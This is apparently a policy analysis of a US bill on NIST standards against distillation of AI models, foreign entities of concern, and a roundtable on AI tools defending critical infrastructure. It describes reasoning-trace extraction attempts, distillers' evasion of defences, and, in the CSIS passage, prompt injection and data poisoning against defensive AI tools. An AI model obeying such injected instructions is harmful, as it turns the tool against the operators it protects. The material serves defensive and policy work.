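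Hidden reasoning traces also need protection, because attackers try to make models reveal them. 许 describes Anthropic's latest controls, which apply to several recent Claude models. New API accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation with some of these models, and older models can't read newer ones' reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning it produced. Two classifiers block attempts to extract reasoning. Accounts that keep trying get lower limits, and since 24 September they have also had to pay for blocked requests. The controls forced some developers to update their software, and honest customers pay when a classifier blocks them by mistake.

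Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this reduction is measured in reasoning tokens.

This is the best result any company has reported for a defence in real use, but it measures how much material attackers took, not how much their student models learned from it. It also covers only the extraction that Anthropic detects. The remaining material could still be valuable. After a 90% cut, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would keep the equivalent of 2.9 million exchanges, more than twice the number of answers that Guha and colleagues used to train their student model. A 99% cut would be a much more serious obstacle, leaving the equivalent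 of 288,000 exchanges.

### Altering the answers

A more ambitious idea is to keep showing the reasoning but make it bad training material. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the teacher chooses each token:

$$\tilde{p}(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\lambda h(x)}$$

Here *p* is the teacher's normal probability for token *x*, *h* estimates how much learning that token would harm a student, and λ sets how strongly *h* changes the probabilities. The provider calculates *h* with a small stand-in student because it can't see the attacker's. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and *h* is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With λ at 0.5, the probabilities become 48% and 52%. The teacher is now slightly more likely to choose the token that was originally less likely, so this defence also worsens the answers that honest customers get.

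Other methods rewrite the trace after the teacher has produced it. Ding and colleagues remove the model's self-talk and reorder its intermediate conclusions. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* uses another model to rewrite the trace, which reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%. Stronger students lost more accuracy, which favours defenders because serious attackers would use strong students.

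The table compares several defences against simple attackers, who train on the answers as they receive them. The results for antidistillation sampling come from Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

| Source | Defence | Effect on the student | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | Heavy paraphrasing | MATH-500: 67.8% to 69.4% | Reworded answers |
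| Jiang | Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | Conversation: 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10; maths and coding almost unchanged | Many wrong answers |
| Ding and colleagues | Rewritten traces | AIME 2024: 54.17% to 46.88% | Reasoning in a different order |
| Libon and colleagues | Antidistillation sampling | School maths: accuracy about 40% lower | Accuracy about 20% lower |

Jiang's results look damning, since deliberately giving false answers to honest customers would be unacceptable even if it worked. But the test was fairly weak, because Jiang's student had already learned to follow instructions and solve problems before it was trained on any of the teacher's answers, and a defence can't remove abilities the student already had. Ding and colleagues' effect is also small in practical terms. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a fall of 7.3 points is about two questions.

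The altered answers protect much less against attackers who adapt. Libon and colleagues found that modest changes in the attacker's resources or access could shrink the effect of antidistillation sampling from 40% to a few percent. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at strengths that reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students of the first two teachers did almost as well after reinforcement learning as a student of the unaltered one. The third teacher did lasting damage, but only because its own performance had become so poor. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a provider to accept, and a company whose customers can switch to a rival would probably agree.

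These defences can also damage the teacher's output in ways that its accuracy doesn't measure. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found cases in which antidistillation sampling left the final answer correct but filled the reasoning with meaningless fragments or made it switch languages midway. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) found that stronger protection often makes the language less natural. Several groups are trying to reduce this damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, aims to make the alterations less noticeable. In some examples from Allouah and colleagues, an altered teacher reached the answer by a shorter and equally valid route, so good protection need not always produce bad reasoning.

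The federal agencies avoid some of the drawbacks of altering responses by doing it only for suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, they suggest reasoning in less depth, reaching correct answers by different reasoning, and changing the style. They would not tell the suspected distiller, because a distiller who knew could switch to another account. Safety researchers and outside evaluators should be told, since hidden changes would make their measurements unreliable.

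False alarms are a problem here too. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which describes a similar way of altering style, assumes that the provider has a reliable detector and acknowledges that false alarms could make honest users' answers worse. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the provider in the earlier example would secretly give worse service to 1,000 honest customers to hinder 95 distillers. Unlike a customer who loses an account, one who receives a shallower analysis of a contract may never know to complain. SecureWorld adds that legitimate heavy users now have reason to wonder whether this is happening to them. If NIST recommends alteration at all, it should probably limit it to changes that keep answers correct, and require providers to be much more confident that a customer is distilling than they would need to be to request identification.

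### Marking the answers

Watermarks and fingerprints don't stop a student from learning. They give the teacher's owner a way to show afterwards where the student learned. In a common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the teacher leans slightly towards one half. A student that trains on enough of this text may pick up the same preference. To test a suspected student, the owner collects *n* tokens of its writing, counts the number *g* that fall in the favoured half, and calculates:

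$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

If 520 of 1,000 tokens fall in the favoured half, *z* is 1.3, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. If 52,000 of 100,000 do, *z* is 12.6, and chance is not a believable explanation. A faint mark can therefore be good evidence if the owner collects enough text. Real tokens depend on one another, so a careful owner would first measure how often the test gives a false match on models that had never seen the teacher's answers.

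A watermark does little harm to honest customers, because it changes the choice between nearly equivalent words. But the teacher model has fewer chances to embed one in code and mathematics, where often only one token is correct, and these are among the subjects that Chinese developers have most wanted to copy.

Such a test could have helped with the dispute over Kimi K3. Moonshot published the model's weights, so if Fable's answers had carried a mark that survived training, an independent laboratory could have looked for it. Finding a mark unique to Fable would also have ruled out older Claude models as the source. The test would not have shown whether Moonshot got the text from its own accounts or from answers posted online. Fable's owner would also have held the secret rule, so others would have had to trust its result unless it gave the rule to a neutral party.

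*Answer-then-Edit* objects that methods of this kind identify copying only after it has happened. That matters less if detection has consequences, and a watermark might support a lawsuit or help the director of NIST decide whom to designate as an entity of concern. But the bill's standards are meant to prevent attacks, and finding a match months later does not directly do that.

### What NIST could standardise now

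Several measures are mature enough for the first edition of a standard: identity checks that scale with a customer's use, contracts that bind resellers, limits on new accounts, restricted access to raw reasoning traces, and a common format for sharing indicators. Providers already use versions of most of them and can reverse mistakes quickly. NIST could also specify what detection must achieve without prescribing an algorithm. A provider would look for groups of accounts under common control, measure its false alarms, and have a person review serious penalties.

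Altered answers and watermarks are still research. NIST could help most by standardising how people test them. Jiang proposes two simple measures:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{\text{student's score with the defence}}{\text{student's score without it}} \qquad \text{DC} = 1 - \frac{\text{teacher's score with the defence}}{\text{teacher's score without it}}$$

A defence should have a low DE (distillation effectiveness) and a DC (burden on customers) close to zero. Antidistillation sampling has a DE of about 0.6 and a DC of 0.2 against a simple attacker. Against the stronger attackers in Libon and colleagues' experiments, DC stays at 0.2 but DE rises almost to 1, which means the defence does almost nothing to stop them.

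One pair of numbers therefore means little unless the tester also describes the attacker. Libon and colleagues want every claim to state how many requests the attacker can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the provider's interface allows. Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that the student should also go through reinforcement learning before the final measurement. Testers should also have people judge whether the reasoning is readable, since an answer can be correct even when the reasoning trace is not readable. None of this needs a finished defence, so NIST could publish a test method while the research continues.

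Companies will consider lost revenue when choosing defences, because distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away business worth trillions of tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, each trillion would bring in $20 million, though much of the traffic was probably input tokens, which are cheaper. A provider with weak defences could pick up those customers. Industry-wide minimum practices would make strict companies less likely to lose business to competitors, at least to those that chose to follow the practices.

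### Whether to publish the defences

Publishing a standard would tell attackers what to expect. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies already switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them, and check the quality of the answers they receive for signs of countermeasures. Companies this well organised could use a list of warning signs to decide how their accounts should behave to avoid detection. CNAS therefore wants CAISI to keep detection methods vague. Secretly altering answers is especially vulnerable to disclosure, because it depends on the suspect not noticing.

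The argument for openness is that secrecy mostly keeps information from the small providers that need it, while attackers can learn a good deal by experimenting. Javaheri and colleagues think attackers probably knew many of their results already. Secrets also leak. Libon and colleagues note that the source code of Claude Code became public in March 2026 and exposed two of Anthropic's defences against distillation. Anthropic published an outline of its newer methods in October. Xu reports that the company wanted to show others that defence was feasible, because attackers would otherwise move to providers with weaker protection.

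Publishing a defence also lets independent researchers find its weaknesses before a company relies on it. They could test antidistillation sampling because its inventors had published it. A provider that keeps its method secret may go on using it without knowing that it doesn't work. Javaheri and colleagues showed one way to limit the risk of publishing. They gave their results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first, and published with the companies' approval.

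Identity checks and restrictions on raw traces still work when attackers have read about them, so NIST could publish those measures in full, along with the test methods. Detection thresholds and lists of suspicious addresses quickly lose value once they are public, so they should stay private. Altered answers are awkward whether NIST publishes the measure or keeps it private, because honest customers ought to know that a provider might secretly give them worse answers, but any notice that reaches them will also reach the distillers.

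## Which foreign entities the bill covers

Most of these defences work the same way whatever country the distiller is in, but the bill aims NIST's standards at "entities of concern". These are foreign persons and organisations with headquarters in a listed country, those directed by a company based there, and any others that the director of NIST designates.

### The list of countries

Johnson's article, which CyberScoop updated the day after Harrigan introduced the bill, lists Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

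The evidence of distillation alone does not explain why the bill lists these four countries. All six companies that the federal agencies named in September are Chinese, and OpenAI linked some distillation to Russia, but none of the main public accusations concerns an Iranian or North Korean developer. The list fits the roundtable's work better, because Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes attackers linked to all four countries using advanced AI agents in their hacking operations.

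The sponsors may simply have followed existing law. Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, restricts the Pentagon's purchases of magnets and certain metals from the same four countries, which it calls "covered nations". The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would establish an AI security centre at NIST by law, uses that definition for its term "foreign adversary".

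The Commerce Department keeps a separate list of foreign adversaries for its rules on imported technology. In January 2025 that list had the same four countries plus two Latin American governments, and it defined China to include Hong Kong. The two extra governments would make little difference to distillation, since neither country has a notable AI developer. The wording on Hong Kong could matter more, because American trade law long treated the city separately from the mainland and a reseller can easily register there. H.R. 8283 makes clear that Hong Kong is covered by naming both it and Macau.

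Only Congress can change the title 10 list, but the Secretary of Commerce can revise the department's list by publishing a notice. A bill tied to Commerce's list would cover a new adversary sooner, but the Secretary could then widen or narrow NIST's task without a vote in Congress. If the sponsors wrote the four names into their bill, a change to either list would not affect it.

Other distillation bills leave more of the choice to officials. H.R. 8283 names only China and Russia. The Secretary of State could add other countries after an assessment of where attacks come from, but only from an export-control list of countries under American arms embargoes. That list includes Iran and North Korea but not Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, so the secretary couldn't add those two even if they became centres for reselling accounts. Under the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), introduced in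 August, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs export controls would identify further countries instead.

### Five cases

H.R. 8283 also uses the term "entity of concern", but defines it more broadly. Besides location and direction, it covers any foreign person whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a country of concern, and any foreign person who conducts or attempts an attack, whatever the country. The two definitions give different answers in several cases:

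| Case | AI Cyber Defense Act, as reported | H.R. 8283 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | If a company in China directs it | Yes |
| American subsidiary of a Chinese company | Probably only by designation | Probably not |
| Independent reseller in a third country | Only by designation | Unclear |
| Chinese researcher at an American university | If a company in a listed country directs the work, or by designation | If someone in a listed country directs the work, or if it counts as an attack |
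| Distiller in an allied country | Only by designation | Yes |

The Singapore subsidiary is easy to classify if its parent runs it from Hangzhou. A start-up is harder to classify if the Chinese company owns 40% of it but leaves the management alone. Ownership would be a more practical test than direction, because a provider can often find a customer's owners in a company register but can't see who gives the orders. NIST's CHIPS Program Office used an ownership test in its 2023 rules to keep semiconductor subsidies from benefiting foreign entities of concern. A company could fall under those rules if investors from a covered nation held 25% of its voting shares, board seats or equity. Anthropic's sales rules exclude companies that are more than 50% owned from places where it doesn't offer Claude.

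A company can also move its headquarters, as the AI start-up Manus did in 2025 when it left China for Singapore. The reported definition would cover a distiller that moved this way only if a company in China still directed it. Moving the training is even easier. IAPS warns that distillers could remotely use American chips in data centres outside the countries of concern. A headquarters test would still cover these distillers, because it doesn't depend on where the chips are.

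H.R. 8283's definition of a foreign person leaves out American subsidiaries of foreign companies. The bill defines a foreign person as anyone who isn't a "United States person", a term that export-control law applies to any company organised under American law. If a Chinese developer registered a company in Delaware and opened accounts in its name, the subsidiary would not be foreign. The parent would still be an entity of concern, but a provider might not know about it. The sponsors of the AI Cyber Defense Act could close this gap by covering any organisation, including an American one, that a company in a listed country owns or directs.

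Independent resellers matter most in practice because Chinese developers bought much of their access from them. A Vietnamese company that sells accounts to anyone who pays does not act under the direction of its Chinese customers. H.R. 8283 has a separate category for such sellers, "fraudulent account network provider", which covers foreign entities that knowingly sell accounts to help entities of concern get around a provider's location limits. But the bill, as introduced, requires officials to identify which entities of concern are such sellers. The Vietnamese company would not be an entity of concern unless selling accounts counted as conducting an attack, so the officials' assessment could leave out the sellers the category describes.

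That category has an exception for services that alter location information so that people in the listed countries can use the internet for free expression. NIST could copy this exception, because a dissident in Tehran and a distiller in Beijing may well use the same tool to hide their location. A standard that treated using the tool as proof of an attack would harm the dissident.

Nationality alone does not make the Chinese researcher an entity of concern under either bill, so a provider that treated a Chinese passport as a warning sign would be going beyond both. The problem with H.R. 8283 is that it covers any foreign person who conducts an attack. Suppose two Chinese citizens in the same laboratory, one on a student visa and one with permanent residence, train a small model on a closed model's answers, in breach of terms that ban all such training. Under H.R. 8283, only the visa holder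 would be an entity of concern, because export-control law counts permanent residents as US persons. The AI Cyber Defense Act avoids this result by using a narrower definition.

The reported wording is unclear about individuals, who don't have headquarters. H.R. 8283 uses the phrase "located or headquartered", which clearly covers a freelance programmer in Shanghai. Harrigan and Whitesides should use the same phrase if their text doesn't already.

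A French or South Korean company that distilled Claude through false accounts would do the same commercial harm as a Chinese one. The AI Cyber Defense Act would cover the French or South Korean company only if the director designated it, and designating it could start a diplomatic dispute over a voluntary standard. However, American companies can sue distillers from those two countries with some hope of collecting damages.

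### What designation would do

Designation would carry no penalty under the bill as Johnson describes it. An AI company could refuse to serve a designated organisation, but it can already refuse almost any foreign customer it distrusts. Small providers and API aggregators without their own investigators would benefit most, because they could easily check new customers against a public list. These checks would stop only customers who gave their real names, not developers that already use false identities. Designation could also hurt a listed company's open business, such as renting cloud servers or recruiting partners.

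A list that carries no penalties can also gain them later. In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress told the Pentagon to publish a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, with few direct consequences for the companies on it. Nearly three years later, Congress barred the Pentagon from contracting with those companies, starting in June 2026. The drone maker DJI, which said it had lost business because of the listing, sued to get off the list and lost in a federal district court in 2025. Congress or a federal agency could attach consequences to NIST's designations in the same way, even if NIST had relied on evidence that seemed adequate for a voluntary standard.

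A company that wanted to challenge its designation might have trouble getting a court to hear the case. American courts generally review an agency's decision only if it has legal consequences, and a designation might have none, even if it hurt the company's reputation. The bill therefore needs its own procedure that gives the company notice, a summary of the evidence, and a way to get off the list. Johnson reports no such procedure and no criteria for the director to apply. He also does not say whether the bill limits designations to foreigners. Without that limit, the director could designate an American start-up that had distilled a rival's model.

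Naming wrongdoers would be an unusual job for NIST. "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations," Thomas Leithauser, a legal analyst at Wolters Kluwer, told News From The States. The House Science Committee amendment would give the director of its proposed centre no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. A designation without penalties is an official finding against a named party, though not a regulation. NIST's guidance normally avoids such findings.

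The CHIPS rules are the nearest precedent. NIST's office wrote the detailed definition, but Congress gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to add an entity for harmful conduct, and required consultation with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. H.R. 8283 would similarly have the State Department identify attackers, working with the agencies that decide export policy. They would have 180 days, and the resulting report to Congress could include a classified annex.

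NIST has no intelligence service, so its director would have to rely on evidence from the AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the outcome, or from agencies that may not let NIST publish it. The wrong dates in the September advisory are a reason for NIST to check such evidence itself. Trusting the NSA has also caused NIST problems before. In 2013, after news reports suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in one of NIST's standards for generating random numbers, NIST had to advise people to stop using it. Companies around the world adopt NIST's standards partly because they regard the agency as technically neutral. It would be safer to let the Secretary of Commerce make any designations, after consulting the intelligence agencies, and leave NIST to write the standards.

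### Whether a standard needs a list at all

A provider deciding whether to slow or block an account usually doesn't know who is behind it. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one can detect the whole campaign. Anthropic already refused to serve China when, it says, operators affiliated with Alibaba gained access under false identities. Listing China in a NIST document would not have identified those operators.

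A provider also wouldn't need to know the country to respond. If a Korean company's account and a Chinese company's account show the same signs of distillation, it makes sense to ask both for identification. Similarly, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has organisations look for unauthorised users without listing the countries they might come from. A distillation standard that required proof of nationality first would delay the response and give attackers another reason to use intermediaries.

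The argument for a list is that providers have weaker legal remedies against attackers in some countries than in others. A company can sue an American distiller for breach of contract and probably enforce a judgment against a French one. It has little chance of enforcing a judgment in Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, so it has to rely more on technical defences against attackers there. It makes sense for Congress to focus NIST's limited staff on the attackers that courts can't reach.

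A list would also make it harder for a large developer to cite NIST's advice as a reason for cutting off an American start-up or university laboratory, because the text would address only attacks by entities of concern. The start-up might still face the same rate limits as everyone else.

The House Science Committee amendment would bar the new centre from making voluntary testing agreements with developers located in a foreign adversary, and from using its power to share information with similar institutes there. A distillation standard will need a comparable rule if American developers exchange lists of suspicious accounts, because a cloud company controlled by a Chinese parent could pass the lists to the distillers.

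NIST could therefore include the list of countries in the parts of its standard on customer ownership checks and information sharing, but leave it out of the definition of an attack and the advice on detection. The bill's wording would probably allow this, because a defence that works against every distiller also works against entities of concern.

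## The AI Cybersecurity Roundtable and AI for defending infrastructure

The list of countries applies only to the distillation standards. The roundtable's standards, the bill's other half, would cover using AI to defend critical infrastructure against attacks from anywhere.

### Members, output and deadlines

Johnson doesn't report who would appoint the roundtable's members, how many there would be or how long they would serve. The director of NIST seems most likely to appoint them, since the roundtable would be part of the agency.

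Johnson and Harrigan mention seats for government, AI companies and security experts, but none for the utilities, hospitals and banks that would use the standards. Leaving them out would be a serious mistake, because the people who run a water plant know how long it can operate by hand and which machines they can't restart. Keith (2026) reports in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* that technology and policy experts have been urging AI developers and infrastructure operators to work together more closely.

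NIST would have to revise Harrigan's off-the-shelf standards often as new models came out, but Johnson reports no deadline for the first edition and no schedule for revisions.

Two earlier bodies give some idea of the time needed. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up an AI Safety and Security Board with 22 members, and published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure that November. In 2015 Congress ordered the creation of a joint group of officials and health companies, which first met in 2017 and published its cybersecurity practices in December 2018. The health group's text was much more practical, so the 19 months it took are probably the better guide to how long what Harrigan wants would take.

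If the bill does not specify how the roundtable would work, the Federal Advisory Committee Act might fill some of the gaps. It requires most bodies that advise the government to have a balanced membership and hold open meetings. It also ends a committee that Congress has created after two years, unless Congress sets a different term. That might be enough time for a first edition but few revisions.

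### Flaws that outpace repairs

Fixing a software flaw requires finding it, writing and testing a patch, and installing the patch on every affected machine. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than installing patches. In May, a bipartisan group of 35 House members asked the National Cyber Director for a joint plan with industry to deal with this, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026).

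Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave an example in a letter of 17 November, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published. In October, AI found serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use. CNN reported that the flaws could affect up to 70% of the world's websites. Governments and companies shut down their sites to install patches. A hospital can't switch off its patient records so easily, and the senators wrote that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months.

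A rise in the number of known flaws can overwhelm an operator that had been keeping up. Suppose a hospital can test and install 20 patches a month, and its suppliers issue 15. If AI doubles that to 30, the hospital falls behind by 10 a month and has 120 uninstalled patches after a year. Attackers can study each published patch to work out which flaw it fixes, and the hospital remains exposed to that flaw until it installs the patch.

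Criminals have started to find flaws with AI too. Sandra Joyce, Google's vice president for threat intelligence, told a House subcommittee in June that Google had caught criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Google and the maker fixed the flaw before the criminals could use it widely. It was the only confirmed case Google had seen by then, though Joyce expected there were others.

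The summer's attacks on water systems had a different cause. Investigators pointed to attackers affiliated with Iran. In late July, hackers hit about 30 systems in Minnesota within 48 hours, according to *After Attacks in Jersey, Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Federal Actions* (2026), a press release from Representative Josh Gottheimer's office. The campaign reached at least a dozen states. The city of Braham, Minnesota, shut its well and treatment plant for several hours, and staff in two New Jersey towns had to turn valves by hand.

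Gottheimer doesn't claim that AI played a part in these attacks. The hackers found pumps and treatment equipment connected directly to the internet, logged in and locked out the operators. CISA had found critical weaknesses in more than one in ten water systems, and over 80% of those weaknesses included software flaws discovered before 2017. A tool that finds more flaws would do little for a utility that still needs somebody to disconnect its pumps from the internet and install patches that have been available for years.

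### What a standard for defensive AI would have to settle

The main question is what an AI tool may do to a live system without asking. The answer should depend on the machine. If a tool wrongly restarts an office computer, someone loses an hour's work, but if it wrongly restarts the controller of a chlorine pump, the water may become unsafe. Even scanning can crash some older controllers. A standard might set limits like these:

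| Action by the AI tool | Office computer | Pump or valve controller |
|---|---|---|
| Read activity records | Automatic | Automatic, from a copy of the data |
| Scan for flaws | Automatic | On a spare, or during maintenance |
| Block a suspicious connection | Automatic, with a time limit | Automatic only for connections that the operator has listed in advance |
| Install a patch | Automatic after a test | An engineer approves it after a test on a spare |
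| Change a pressure or chemical setting | Does not arise | Never |

The rules for blocking connections are the hardest to get right. An attack can spread in minutes, so a tool that has to wait for someone to approve a block in the middle of the night may be no better than having no tool. But the suspicious connection could be the plant's own engineer logging in from home to deal with an emergency.

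Testing is difficult because the failures that matter are rare. If a tool installs *n* patches without breaking anything, the highest failure rate that is still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 successful patches, the true failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 successful patches. A utility that installs 50 patches a year would need 60 years to collect that record, but 100 utilities that pooled their results would need about seven months, provided their equipment was similar. The roundtable would be a good place to pool them.

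AI-enabled defence has hardly any track record yet. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), strongly supports it but finds that the best results so far come from controlled or pilot settings. The report also describes how attackers can target the defensive tools themselves, either by hiding instructions in text that a tool reads to turn it against its owner, or by feeding it false data to distort its baseline for normal activity. A useful test would therefore include an attacker who knows that the tool is there. CSIS also cites experts who warn that AI introduces new flaws in more than 10% of its coding work, so someone should check each patch independently of the tool that wrote it.

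Utilities can't run such tests on a working power grid. A House bill, H.R. 7696, would authorise $100 million for universities and national laboratories to build test sites that simulate large attacks on the grid, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Cyber Grid Protection Resilient Development Act of 2026* (2026). The roundtable could say what a tool must achieve at these sites before a utility trusts it.

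Developers and operators may disagree about who should approve a fix. Joyce counts it as an advantage that CodeMender, Google's AI security agent, can write, check and apply patches without a human bottleneck. That makes sense for a software library whose owner can undo a bad change in seconds. For a controller or a hospital scanner, the manufacturer often has to confirm that a patch is safe, while only the operator knows when the machine can stop. A rule that "a human" must approve each patch wouldn't specify which of them is responsible. It would be better for the manufacturer to decide whether the patch works and the operator to decide when to install it, with a temporary block on the network in the meantime.

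The standard should also cover what happens if the tool becomes unavailable. A utility that depended on one closed model could lose its defence overnight, as Fable's customers lost access in June. An open-weight model running on the utility's own computers would avoid that risk and keep maps of its network on site, but it would probably be less capable and would need someone to maintain it.

### Where the roundtable would overlap

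Several parts of the government already do some of this work, and members of Congress have asked for more:

| Measure | Lead | What it offers infrastructure operators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | General outcomes, including for AI-enabled defence | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | CISA and Treasury | Easier access to AI tools, and a clearinghouse for flaws | Signed 2 June 2026 |
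| Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act | CISA | Free AI tools and technical help | Introduced in September 2026 |
| November letter from Cantwell and Rounds | NIST and CISA | Standards for defensive tools and agents | A request |

The Profile comes closest in subject. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) explains that one of the Profile's three focus areas, "Defend", covers AI-enabled cyber defence. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January. Like the Cybersecurity Framework, the Profile lists outcomes and mostly lets organisations choose how to achieve them. The roundtable could add detail the Profile lacks by settling what a tool may do to a pump controller, but another list of outcomes would duplicate it.

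NIST has other plans that overlap with the bill. In a presentation, the agency included plans to work with industry on AI agents that protect critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). National Law Review reports that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative will hold technical meetings to inform voluntary guidelines. NIST could turn either effort into something like the roundtable without new legislation.

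President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has gone furthest in practice. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance, including measures to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, with frontier models where appropriate. It gave the Treasury the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms them, decides which to fix first and helps distribute patches. A developer can also volunteer to give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government then choose the partners for early access together. The order doesn't cover how a utility should supervise an AI tool, and it depends on money that Congress has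 already provided.

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings companies and agencies together to plan for attacks, ran two exercises on AI incidents in 2024 and published a guide to sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. In December 2025, CISA and agencies in several allied countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems, in which they advised operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions. The roundtable should start from those principles and could turn them into limits and tests specific enough for a utility to put in a contract.

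Starks reports that Gottheimer's bill would authorise $100 million from 2027 to 2031 for a CISA pilot programme, with priority for nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has announced a smaller test in Texas, where companies volunteer their AI services to water utilities, but critics point out that it has no significant budget. The Gottheimer pilot would complement the roundtable well. It would give small operators powerful tools, which the roundtable can't provide, and the roundtable would work out what those tools may safely do and learn from the pilot's failures. The two bills put the work in different departments, so Congress would need to tell CISA and NIST to cooperate.

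Cantwell and Rounds have asked for much of this twice. In an October letter, they asked for a Commerce Department centre called CAISSI, apparently CAISI under a new name, to lead on standards for advanced AI, with much more independent testing, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Their November letter, to the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, is closer to the roundtable's job. In it, they ask NIST to write standards for defensive AI tools and for the agents that search for flaws, with limits on their access, continuous monitoring and audits. They also propose a national challenge to shorten the time between the discovery of a serious flaw and effective protection. NIST would measure that time.

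If the task force agreed to all of this, the roundtable would have little left to do. But a letter doesn't oblige anyone to act, and a task force may not outlast the administration that created it. In January 2025, two months after its AI board's framework came out, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. A law establishing the roundtable would make it harder to disband, although an administration could still decline to staff it.

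The roundtable would also need companies to talk frankly about attacks and failed defences. CNAS (2026) expects sharing of threat information to fall sharply without the legal protection of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose future was uncertain in March. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House AI bill would renew that law. The roundtable can't provide such protection itself, so a company that feared a lawsuit might disclose very little.

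### The risk of industry capture

Large developers could shape the standards to favour what they sell, even without bad faith. In her testimony, for example, Joyce recommends a four-step cycle of preparing, scanning, repairing and monitoring, and Google sells a service built around the same cycle. Every step is sensible, but if the roundtable adopted the cycle as its standard, Google's product would already comply and its competitors would have to rearrange theirs.

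A standard can also shut out small companies by assuming resources that only large ones have. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST about this in comments on AI agents. For example, a rule that every tool needs round-the-clock monitoring by its developer would be much easier for Google and Microsoft to meet than for a ten-person firm that adapts an open-weight model for water plants.

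Harrigan's answer is to include independent experts, but their independence may be limited. Johnson reports that AI companies and auditors they choose do almost all the testing of frontier models. Chris Painter, who runs one of those auditors, METR, told Congress that OpenAI tightly controls who gets access to its unreleased models. Nondisclosure agreements stop researchers who get access from discussing some of what they find. Experts also have a reason to avoid criticizing a developer if they need its permission to study its next model.

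Keeping the developers out would be worse. CSIS notes that the field has relatively few technical experts and that almost all of them work in the private sector. The DHS board is some evidence that developers can sit on such a body without taking it over. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with academics and representatives of an airline and civil rights groups. Its framework gave duties to AI developers and cloud companies as well as to infrastructure operators. However, those duties were voluntary, and the large developers had already promised some of them to the White House in 2023, so the board never had to make its most powerful members accept something they opposed.

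According to News From The States, Bhavin Shah, the head of the AI start-up Moveworks, told a House committee that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework was "actually pretty good" and that his company followed many of its recommendations. Public and private experts had written the framework together. One executive's praise is weak evidence, but it shows that a framework written with industry can be useful to a smaller company.

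The safest protection is probably to set the roundtable's mix of members in law, as Congress did for NIST's Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board. Of that board's 12 ordinary members, four come from the technology industry, including at least one from a small or medium-sized company, four are experts who don't work for technology producers, and four come from the government. The roundtable could use the same division and give some of the expert seats to infrastructure operators. It could also check whether a small firm's product, or an open-weight model, could meet a draft's requirements.

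### Utilities without the staff

The United States has about 150,000 public water systems. Of these, 97% serve small or mid-sized communities, and they often have only a handful of employees and no full-time security team. Even a good standard may not help a utility whose staff have no time to read it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) reports that witnesses at the June hearing wanted better basic security at state and local level so that AI defences could work properly.

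The health group faced the same problem and wrote one volume of manageable length for small practices and another for larger organisations. In 2021 Congress also told the health department to consider whether an organisation had followed recognised security practices, including the group's, when deciding penalties after a breach. The roundtable could also write a separate volume for small organisations, but creating a similar incentive to use it would require another law.

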